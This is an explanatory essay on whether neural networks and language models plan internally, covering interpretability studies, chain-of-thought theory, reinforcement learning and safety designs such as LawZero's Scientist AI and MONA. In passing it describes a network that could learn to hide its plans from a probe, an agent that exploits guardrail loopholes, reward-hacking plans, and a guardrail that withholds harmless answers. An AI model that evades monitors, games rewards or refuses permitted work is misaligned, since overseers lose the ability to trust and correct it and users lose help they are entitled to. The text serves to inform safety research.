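In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended with "grab it". The model's next line ended with "rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey's team found activations for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them made the line end with "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit. The team could also insert an unrelated word, "green", and get a line that ended with it. This is good causal evidence of planning, but it comes from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't inspect.

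Other models may write the same poem without planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as planning if some of its activations point to a later word and suppressing them early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and makes the later word disappear. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, ended the same couplet with "habit" but failed this test. The activations for "habit" mattered only when the model reached the last word, so it seems to have improvised.

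The same model both planned and improvised when it wrote short programs. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which meant writing a comma, more code and eventually the number 1. Activations for the 1 were already present before the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, did just as well on the improvised cases but worse on those that involved planning. Instruction training seems to have improved an existing ability to plan.

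Hanna and Ameisen studied shorter plans in five Qwen-3 models. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the largest of the five, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Suppressing the activations for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen wrongly.

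Couplets were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the activations for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so the models were carrying the rhyme forward without doing much to prepare for it.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their interventions changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also removed the first line and the final word of a couplet and asked the model to complete what was left. The model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the remaining words had apparently led towards it.

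Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues' method worked on every model when they changed the activations at the last word of the first line, which is close to changing the word itself. A model that made no plan and only looked back at "fright" when producing the rhyme would respond the same way.

Changing the activations at the line break is a better test, and it gives much weaker evidence of planning. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, because those models kept attending to the first line's last word. Probes alone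 would have suggested that all three models had planned the rhyme. The interventions used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between models was large.

Planning increased with size within the Qwen-3 family, so today's much larger models may plan further ahead. Training matters too. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during ordinary training a language model is always given the correct preceding words, even if it would have predicted "a" where "an" was needed. It never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model does have to continue from its own earlier output, which may encourage planning.

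### Recognising a pattern or comparing alternatives

A network could represent future moves without planning them. Experienced chess players often recognise a standard attack and know how it usually continues. A network might likewise learn which moves tend to follow a position without comparing where different moves would lead.

An image model that plays chess may work in this way. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator trained to mark the best move on a picture of a board. The researchers used probes to look inside the model for the squares of the opponent's reply and of the model's own next move, neither of which it had to draw. On a scale where 100 is perfect and chance is below 3, the probes scored 47.8 for the reply and 47.1 for the model's next move, compared with 40.9 and 41.4 for probes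 given the board and the correct first move. The model therefore represents something about later moves that is not obvious from the board, but the researchers did not test whether changing this information would change the move it chooses.

Other results suggest that the model doesn't search. It forms its picture over several rounds of computation, and more rounds should help if it is comparing lines of play, but it found the best move in 62.5 per cent of puzzles with one round and 56.0 per cent with 20. A related video model draws a whole line of play, including the opponent's replies. Razlighi and colleagues replaced the drawn reply with a strong or a weak one, and the model's first move changed in only 0.8 per cent of puzzles. Training the model to draw the continuation had improved its first moves, but its choice of first move hardly depended on the continuation it drew.

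Recognition of this kind can still solve many hard puzzles. In 462 puzzles where Stockfish had to search at least six levels deep, the image model found the right move 38 per cent of the time. Copying the most common move from the 16 most similar training positions found it 18 per cent of the time.

The Sokoban experiments are the best answer to the objection. The network's routes compete, blocked routes disappear, extra computation improves the plan, and changing the plan changes what the player does. The network still compares routes crudely, because it doesn't add up the expected reward of each one as a textbook planner would. The interventions on Leela show that later moves affect its choice of the first one, and Cruz's results suggest that it compares several lines. The evidence for comparison in language models is weak. Claude had activations for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line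 break, but that doesn't show that it evaluated where each would lead.

### What a ban on planning would have to prevent

A ban on search procedures and separate world models would not have excluded the Sokoban network, because its design contains neither. Removing the repeated passes through its layers would not have been enough to prevent planning either, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version that made one pass per move and in a residual network, a standard design for image recognition. If planning helps with a task, training may produce it wherever the network has the capacity for it. Networks with the repeated-pass design outperform MuZero at Sokoban, so in this case the system without a built-in planner seems to have avoided the efficiency cost by learning to plan.

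Learned planning affects how to read the measured gaps. Leela's network loses several hundred Elo points without its search program, but it keeps whatever strength it gets from internal look-ahead. Removing both would presumably weaken it more. The Sokoban results roughly indicate how large the difference could be. Taufeeque and colleagues report that extra thinking time raised the original network's solve rate by 4.7 per cent, and that erasing stored routes in their own network lowered its solve rate by 57.6 per cent.

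The larger figure probably overstates the loss from preventing planning, because the network had learned to depend on those routes. A network that could never store routes might have developed better rules of thumb. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would train two networks with the same data and computation, prevent one from planning, and use interventions to confirm that the restriction worked.

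It is also unclear how to impose such a restriction. A network with very few layers and no memory has little room for internal search, but it would be worse at other tasks that need a long chain of computation. Developers could penalise activations that a probe identifies as a plan, but the network might then learn to store the plan in a form the probe can't detect.

If the restriction fails, the developer may end up with a planner whose objective nobody wrote down. The Sokoban network lost a little reward for every step during training, but its stored routes don't represent their own length. It tends to take short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that plans internally towards an objective of its own. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban. But a developer could read the objective of a hand-written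 planner and limit its search depth directly, whereas researchers took several years to work out how one small network plans in a single puzzle.

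## What do language models gain from reasoning and from reinforcement learning?

Commercially, this question matters most for language models, which start out as imitators. In *pretraining*, developers train a network on a vast amount of text to predict each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, where the experts are the people who wrote the text. The network runs through its layers once to produce each token. A model that has to answer in a single pass is about as close to a reactive policy as a language model can get.

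Developers now add written reasoning and reinforcement learning to language models. In *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers, which increases the computation behind each answer. Reinforcement learning changes what the training favours. Each method can be used without the other, since a model can learn to write out steps purely by imitating worked solutions, and reinforcement learning can train a model to answer immediately. Commercial reasoning models use both, so it is easy to credit one with the benefits of the other.

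### Following a shuffled cup

Five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in place 1. Someone swaps the cups in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 2 and 4. The ball moves to place 3, then to place 4, stays there during the third swap, and ends up in place 2. Anyone who writes down the ball's place after every swap can follow a list of swaps of any length, because each step needs only the last place written down and the next swap.

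A transformer reads the whole list at once, and its number of layers limits how many calculations it can do in a row in one pass, however long the list is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the number of layers and the precision of the network's numbers are both fixed, one pass can compute only what small fixed-depth circuits can. These are the circuits that can't solve Zhu and colleagues' odd-or-even task, and they can't follow five shuffled cups either. If the precision can grow slowly with the length of the input, the network can do somewhat more, and the proof that it can't follow the cups then depends on a standard conjecture about circuits.

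Writing out steps removes the limit. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. To work out "B and not A", for example, the model first writes the value of "not A". On the next pass, it looks up that value and the value of B, combines them, and writes the result. Each written token is the output of one gate. That output becomes part of the input, so the next pass can use all its layers to build on it.

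A few reasoning steps add little to what a model can compute. Ten yes-or-no steps have only 1,024 possible outcomes, and a wide enough circuit could try all of them in parallel. This is why, as Li and colleagues found, a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds nothing to what a fixed-precision network can do in one pass. Under different assumptions, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems.

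The steps also have to contain something useful. In an earlier experiment, researchers prompted a model to write a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been, and the model did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues' theory explains why, since dots don't carry intermediate results forward.

Written steps could help simply because worked solutions give the network more to learn from. Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers in three ways. Some learned only from final answers, others learned to write the steps, and a third group received the correct intermediate results as extra training labels but couldn't write them down and read them back. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, the networks that didn't write steps mostly scored about 20 per cent, which is what guessing among five answers would score. The extra labels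 helped, but writing the steps helped far more, especially in networks with few layers. So most of the gain on these problems came from the extra computation. The experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, and the networks that wrote steps learned to do so by imitating worked solutions.

The theorem is only a weak limit for shuffled cups, because a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and thirty for a billion. If each round took two layers, a network with 60 layers would have enough depth for any list a person is likely to give it. Training may still fail to find this method, as it apparently did in the small networks. Other problems have no known shortcut like this, such as working out the output of a circuit with 1,000 gates where any gate may depend on any earlier one. On these problems, the depth needed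 in one pass can grow much faster, so written steps help more.

Written reasoning also takes more computation. Following 1,000 swaps in writing takes about 1,000 passes through the network, whereas a network that could combine the swaps in pairs would need one.

### A path that prediction does not find

The limits above restrict what a network can compute even with the best possible weights. Imitation can also fail to teach a network a task that it is able to do. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a very simple example.

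In one puzzle, a star has five arms, each a chain of four numbered points leading out from the centre. The model gets a shuffled list of all the links, along with the numbers at the centre and at the tip of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that tip. The only hard part is choosing the first point, because five arms leave the centre. Starting from the tip is easy because only one link leads into each point, so a few look-ups give the whole path in reverse.

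Models trained on 200,000 such puzzles learned the training examples perfectly but chose an arm at random on new ones, with an accuracy of about 50 per cent with two arms and 20 per cent with five. This happened with transformers, including one that had already been trained on ordinary text, and with Mamba, a different type of network.

This happens because imitation training shows the model the correct second point on a path while it learns to predict the third, so it only has to look up which link leads on from there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from the later points. That leaves only the first point to learn from, and its label shows which arm was right but not how to find it.

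Finding the method from that label alone is like guessing the combination to a lock. Suppose the model has to chain three look-ups, with ten possible operations for each. Only one of the 1,000 combinations works, and getting two operations right scores no better than getting none right. With nine look-ups, there are a billion combinations. More data doesn't help, because the shortcut fits any number of examples.

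Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this explanation in several ways. When they gave a trained model a random first point, it almost always followed that arm to the end, whether or not the arm led to the goal. When they trained models to write the path backwards, even small ones learned the task. They also hid the earlier points during training, so the model had to predict the whole path from the puzzle alone. This worked on some of the easier stars, but on most the models couldn't even fit the training data.

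In this failure the model never learned the plan, whereas in the compounding errors of imitation it may have learned a good plan that it fails to carry out. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no program wrapped around the model could then recover a plan. That seems too strong for a star with five arms, where a program that checked each path and tried again would need only five attempts on average. The argument is more convincing for tasks with many such choices in a row, since guessing ten two-way choices takes about a thousand attempts.

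### Repairs to the training objective

Later work suggests that the problem is the training objective. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that the usual type of language model can represent a solution, but whether ordinary training can find one is treated as an open question. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the problem to optimisation under the next-token objective, and calls the star task a minimal adversarial example.

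One fix is to make the model predict several tokens ahead during training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, using extra outputs that they ignored during testing, so the finished model still wrote one token at a time. On stars with two arms, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent after training on half a million examples. They also tested Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and small true-or-false puzzles like those in Jonsson and colleagues' proof. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

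| Tokens predicted at each point in training | Countdown | True-or-false puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain is very large on one task and small on the other, so looking further ahead doesn't always help much. For a simplified two-layer network, Huang and colleagues proved how multi-token training works on the star. Predicting the second token trains the first layer to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then look up the point that leads to it, so the network learns to work backwards. They also found that multi-token training helped on a branching tree, where every point requires a choice and the Clever Hans shortcut isn't available.

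Multi-token prediction can fail on larger star graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that two versions of it failed on stars with five arms of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved every test case. Multi-token objectives may also hurt next-token prediction. In a test on short stories, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several of them made the networks' internal representations noticeably worse for this task. The method that paper proposes trains the network to predict its own next internal state instead.

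In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained a model that, at chosen points, feeds its internal activations back into itself for several rounds before committing to a token. Training compares each round with one of the tokens that actually come next. The model did substantially better than ordinary models on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task, but the method uses both a new training objective and more computation, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

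Written reasoning would also solve the star task if the model wrote the path backwards first and then copied it out in the right order, but the model would have to learn to do this. A reward for reaching the correct tip gives roughly the same information as the label on the first point, so reinforcement learning has no obvious advantage if the model answers immediately. Reinforcement learning could help if the model sometimes wrote the path backwards by chance, because those attempts would succeed more often and training would make them more common.

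### One model with and without reasoning

The cleanest commercial measurements come from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that extended reasoning raised the model's score from about 23 to 61 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition, and from 68 to 78 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain was larger in mathematics, where solutions tend to need more steps in a row.

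Even these comparisons probably understate what written steps contribute, because a model with reasoning switched off can still write out its working in the answer. It seldom answers in a single pass.

Reasoning can also lower a model's score, because extra computation helps only if the model can use it and stops in time. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, scores only 7.9 per cent on a 500-question mathematics test with reasoning on, but between 44 and 52 per cent with reasoning off and the same limit on length. With reasoning on, the model repeats itself on 93 per cent of the questions until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens, so the whole test uses at least 15 million tokens, most of them useless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of the model's weights, which cut the share of runaway answers to 33.1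 per cent and raised the score to 48.1 per cent, about the same as the original model's score without reasoning.

Running costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer uses about 21 times as much computation as one that writes only the answer. Developers now let customers choose how much to spend. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, each with about five or six levels of reasoning effort. A weaker model can also partly compensate by writing more. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* (华尔街见闻) gives Raschka's example from the GPT-5.6 family, in which Luna used 80 per cent more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. Luna would be cheaper for that work if its price per token were less than about 56 per cent of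 Sol's.

### Getting better at answering without steps

Models have become better at solving problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, as measured by *perplexity*. A model has a perplexity of 8 if it is on average as uncertain about the next token as it would be among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity could do more without written steps, and some changes to the network's design also helped. Reinforcement learning instead increased the models' control over what their written reasoning contains. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

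Better imitation reduces the need for written reasoning, at least on problems of a given difficulty. This resembles the trade-off in Hex, where more training could replace search during play.

A *looped transformer* sends its activations through the same layers several times, so it does more calculations in a row in one pass. The news outlet The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra works this way. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the chain of calculations in current frontier models, including Astra, is no more than about twice as long as in GPT-4. If so, extra depth can explain only part of the improvement in single-pass answers. It also adds far fewer calculations in a row than written reasoning does, since writing 10,000 tokens multiplies the number by 10,000. Much of the improvement probably comes from models having learned more facts and shortcuts, which won't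 help with a long serial problem that has no shortcut. Raschka attributes Astra's shorter written reasoning to stronger models making fewer mistakes and backtracking less.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes several solutions to a problem whose answer a program can check. If four out of sixteen are correct, training makes every token in those four more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. Whether a token becomes more likely therefore depends on how the whole attempt turned out, whereas in pretraining it depends on whether the token matches what a person wrote next.

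*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common recipe that begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which here means training the model to imitate long worked solutions, and continues with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's confidence in this kind of training to mid-2023 and says it unlocked pretrained models' existing ability to form their own chains of thought.

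Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules, for example the value of the picture cards. Models trained by reinforcement learning performed much better under the new rules than models trained to imitate solutions, which tended to keep applying the old ones. Some imitation before reinforcement learning was still useful, because it taught the model to write answers in a form the checker could read.

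Results for broader skills are less clear-cut. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites Huan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in other subjects more than supervised fine-tuning did. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that the transfer is uneven and that models need additional training data to improve on rarer tasks.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any one of many attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems when each model had a few hundred.

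Two imaginary problems show how this can happen. The table gives the chance of success in per cent, assuming that attempts are independent.

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 2 | 60 |
| Problem A, 256 attempts | 99 | 100 |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1 | 0 |
| Problem B, 256 attempts | 92 | 0 |

Training can make a model far more reliable on one problem while removing an unusual approach that occasionally worked on another. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes the model more likely to use methods it already learned in pretraining.

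Even if that is right, training saves many attempts. On problem A, the original model needs 50 attempts on average for each success, and the trained model needs fewer than two. With the original model, somebody also has to pick out the successful attempt, which may be harder than producing it.

The comparison has other weaknesses. With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in the mathematics competition, 256 random guesses will include it 23 per cent of the time. Nearly any answer has some chance of appearing, so whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows. On long tasks, training that only makes good steps more common can determine whether a model succeeds within a practical number of attempts. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 100-step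 task about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it in 37 per cent of attempts.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied more directly in *ProRL*. They trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original model had failed at every attempt. Whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that the original could not may therefore depend on how long the training lasts and which tasks it includes.

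### Why a reward should help at all

Developers often have no program that can check a language model's answers, so they collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The language model then learns by reinforcement from the reward model's scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) examines why this usually works better in practice than training the language model directly on the judgements, even though the reward model can't add any information beyond what the judgements contain.

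Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. For example, checking a solution to the true-or-false puzzles is much quicker than finding one. A limited number of human judgements may therefore be enough to train a model to score answers, but not enough to train one to write them. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to search for a model that writes high-scoring answers. When they changed the task so that producing an answer was about as easy as judging it, the advantage largely disappeared.

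Here the developer uses more computation in order to need less data. World Action Planner made the same trade when it used a function that could score new tasks instead of fresh demonstrations. The puzzle doesn't arise when the reward comes from running a program's tests or checking a sum, because such a reward contains information that the demonstrations lack. This information also explains how a language model can surpass its demonstrators.

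### Whether either addition is planning

Only some written reasoning is planning. A model that tracks the shuffled cups has one correct thing to write at each step, so it has no alternatives to compare. A model plans when it writes down two possible moves, works out what each would lead to and picks the better one, as the chess model of Schultz and colleagues did. Both kinds of reasoning use the same ability to write and reread. A designer who wants to ban search but keep the benefits of written reasoning on serial problems would have to allow some kinds of written step and forbid others. Even then, a model might make the forbidden comparison in a few words or in its activations.

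Reinforcement learning of this kind isn't planning either, because training rewards what happened and doesn't have to predict anything. But it removes two of the restrictions of pretraining. The model no longer learns only by imitation, and training can now reinforce a token for a result that comes thousands of tokens later. If comparing options in writing leads to more correct answers, training will reinforce that too, even though no one set out to train a planner.

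Reasoning and reinforcement learning also help in different ways. A single pass may be unable to solve a long serial problem however well the model is trained, in which case only more computation, such as written reasoning steps, will help. Reinforcement learning reduces the number of attempts a model needs on a problem it already solves occasionally. The gains are hard to separate in commercial models because they learn to use written steps well largely through reinforcement learning. Separating the gains would require four versions of one model, with reasoning only, reinforcement learning only, both, and neither, all trained with the same data and computation.

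A developer who rules out reinforcement learning can still get some of its benefits by imitation. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model extended the range of problems it could solve, whereas reinforcement learning did not. If the stronger model learned from rewards, the model that imitates it learns methods that those rewards selected, much as the ChessBench network learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. In that case, someone still had to spend compute on trial and error to train the stronger model, even though the second model was trained only by imitation.

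## What do safety designs that limit planning give up?

Some safety researchers want to restrict planning. LawZero's Scientist AI would learn to predict from fixed data and get no reward for the effects of its predictions. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, trains an agent to consider only its next step, while an overseer judges where that step is likely to lead. Process-based training rewards a language model for sound reasoning steps instead of correct answers. In all three, a person or another program does some of the planning that the trained system doesn't, and this has its own drawbacks.

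### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, created the nonprofit LawZero to develop the Scientist AI. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring some outcomes to others, and *intelligence* means learning efficiently and reasoning well. LawZero wants the Scientist AI to have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness.

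The core of the design is the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. It trains on roughly the same text as language models, but with different labels. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs are labelled as facts. Everything else is labelled as a claim that somebody made, and the Predictor must estimate whether the claim is true.

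Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from prior beliefs and the evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of the bridges in a county are closed, and a website reports a closure for 90 per cent of the closed bridges and 20 per cent of the open ones. A model that imitates the website learns to write "the bridge is closed". The Predictor should treat the report as evidence and answer

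(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning the effects of a prediction can't influence the training run that produced the Predictor. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results. According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, this requirement also stops developers from choosing between two saved versions of the Predictor based on which did better after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an action, including those of its own answers.

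The Scientist AI therefore keeps the learned world model and can forecast as far ahead as the user likes. The short horizon applies to its training signal, which Fornasiere and colleagues say must concern only the accuracy of the current answer. Like an imitator, the Predictor learns without reward, but it is supposed to explain what people say instead of copying it. It can also reason before answering. A component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor judges how likely they are.

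### Expected and measured costs

LawZero hasn't yet published a measurement of a trained Scientist AI's capabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a theory paper from July 2026, leaves empirical validation to future work. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether existing language models detect changes to their own activations.

The theory doesn't put an upper bound on the efficiency loss either. Its accuracy results show that the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior with enough data and computation, but they don't show how much is needed. Calculating the posterior exactly is usually intractable.

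Bengio expects the Scientist AI to lose little efficiency or even gain some. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that it should be more capable than a standard model given equal data and computation. One reason he gave is that its reasoning would have to break down into coherent steps, as a proof does. Another is that knowledge of causes remains useful when circumstances change. Richens and Everitt's theorem on causal models lends some support to the second reason, but it doesn't show that LawZero's training would find the causes efficiently. Bengio also expects the Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as other models, because it can use the same networks and optimisation methods.

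LawZero plans to test these expectations by training models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain larger existing models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. If benchmark scores fall after this retraining, the Scientist AI method might have little to do with it. Bengio said that most open models LawZero tried lost benchmark points after a little extra training on anything, probably because they had overfitted the benchmarks. Giving a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training would help to show how much of the drop comes from the method.

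The design itself requires some extra computation. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding program runs a check called the guardrail, which is itself a small act of planning. It uses the Predictor to estimate how likely harm would be if the program released the answer and if it withheld it. Each answer therefore takes three predictions instead of one, plus any work by the Explainer.

A developer could also use the Predictor to monitor an ordinary AI agent. Bengio agreed that training a second model of equal ability would roughly double the computing bill, though he thinks a monitor that specialises in predicting harm could be smaller. A company that uses a full-size language model as a monitor already pays a similar bill.

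The guardrail also blocks answers when the risk is too uncertain. Bengio considers this a strength, and it is one for dangerous requests. But if there is little data on a subject, the system may also withhold many harmless answers. A test that scores only the answers it gives would not measure this loss.

Learning from new experience would also be slower. The developer can add recent observations to the Predictor's input, but those observations can change its weights only when it is later retrained on a larger dataset. A reinforcement learning system, by contrast, can adjust after each batch of trials.

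### Learning without choosing what to observe

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the best way to do science is to actively seek out information, so LawZero would always be behind laboratories whose systems can explore. The difference can be large. Suppose one of a pipe's 1,000 sections leaks, and a test at any joint shows which side the leak is on. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining stretch finds the leak in about 10 tests. If the joints are instead picked at random, finding it takes about 1,500 tests on average, because the tests must include the joints at both ends of the leaking section.

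Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI would not look on its own for tests that show which of two theories is right. If both fit past observations equally well, it averages their predictions. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) similarly described it as a theoretical scientist who doesn't plan experiments, though people could later use it to plan them.

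He replies that a good predictor can be used to calculate which experiment would be most informative. The standard measure is *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Testing the middle of the pipe gains one bit, while testing the first joint gains about 0.01 bits because the result is almost certain beforehand. A program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each result of each test is, calculate the gains, and choose the test with the highest gain among those that pass the guardrail. It would find the leak in about 10 tests, even though the Predictor does not have finding it as a goal.

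This solution works for the pipe, but it requires the program to plan, and some experiments need more planning. Building a microscope reveals little about cells until somebody looks through it. A program that chose each action by its immediate information gain might never build one, just as the grid robot with a horizon of five steps never fetches the key. To build one, the program would have to search further ahead or ask the Predictor about information that would arrive much later.

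The critic also argued that a system can't work out causes from correlations unless it acts on the world or makes causal assumptions. A commenter replied that helpful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that such a system would only index human knowledge.

A system that cannot run experiments can still learn about causes from records of experiments others have run. If doctors assigned a drug at random and wrote down what happened, for example, the system could use their data as evidence of the drug's effects. Bengio says the Scientist AI could train on records of what any agent did and what followed. The inability to experiment therefore matters most for questions on which nobody has yet run the right experiment, and new science has many of them.

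A system may also need to choose what to think about. LawZero leaves this choice to the component that proposes explanations, which Fornasiere and colleagues call the generator. They allow it to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because a neutral estimator evaluates them afterwards. Checking an argument is often easier than inventing one, so this design could save a lot of computation. It would fail if the generator found misleading arguments that the estimator wrongly accepted, and only experiments can show how often that would happen.

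### An agent built around the Predictor

Bengio no longer presents the Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. In the summary of his 2026 talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he wrote that, apart from control of a body, agentic abilities may be the most significant gap between AI and human-level intelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to build an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees.

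An agent built on the Predictor would use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely that action is to cause harm. With 20 possible actions, that takes 40 predictions per decision. The ChessBench program chooses its moves by the same method and is weaker than Stockfish, which searches further ahead. An agent that looked only one step ahead might likewise be weaker than one that searched further.

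It could also favour actions whose forecasts are too optimistic, as MR.Q did when Chang and colleagues added search to it. Bengio worries about a similar problem, in which an agent learns to find actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. He proposes that the Predictor estimate its own uncertainty and that the agent avoid actions whose forecasts are unreliable. He would also train the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that the agent never becomes better at finding loopholes than the guardrail is at closing them.

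Similar caution helped MRS.Q, the corrected version of that agent, but MRS.Q also tried its chosen actions and learned from the results throughout training. The Scientist AI would have to rely on recorded experience until its next training run. Bengio says the agent would need about as much computing power and as large a network as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford alone.

### MONA: a short horizon and a far-sighted overseer

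MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to stop agents from learning plans that earn high reward in ways nobody intended, even if people can't recognise those plans as harmful. Instead of rewarding an action for what happens many steps later, MONA trains it only on

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. The overseer gives this score without waiting to see what happens. MONA thus imposes a short horizon on training but allows world models and search.

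In the key-and-door puzzle, the starting state is worth 0.28 to a robot that follows the shortest route. A step towards the key raises this to 0.31, so an overseer who knows the route gives that step an approval score of about 0.03. A step away lowers the value to 0.25 and gets about −0.03. A robot that maximizes only its next approval score will fetch the key, unlock the door and reach the goal. It may learn faster than usual, because it gets useful feedback on all 13 actions from the beginning.

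Suppose the wall has a gap that the overseer hasn't noticed, and that puts the goal five moves away. Using the gap would make the starting state worth 0.66. But the first step towards it leads away from the key, so the overseer gives that step a lower score. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could find the gap by accident, and the reward at the goal would then reinforce every step that led there. Under MONA, that reward reinforces only the last step.

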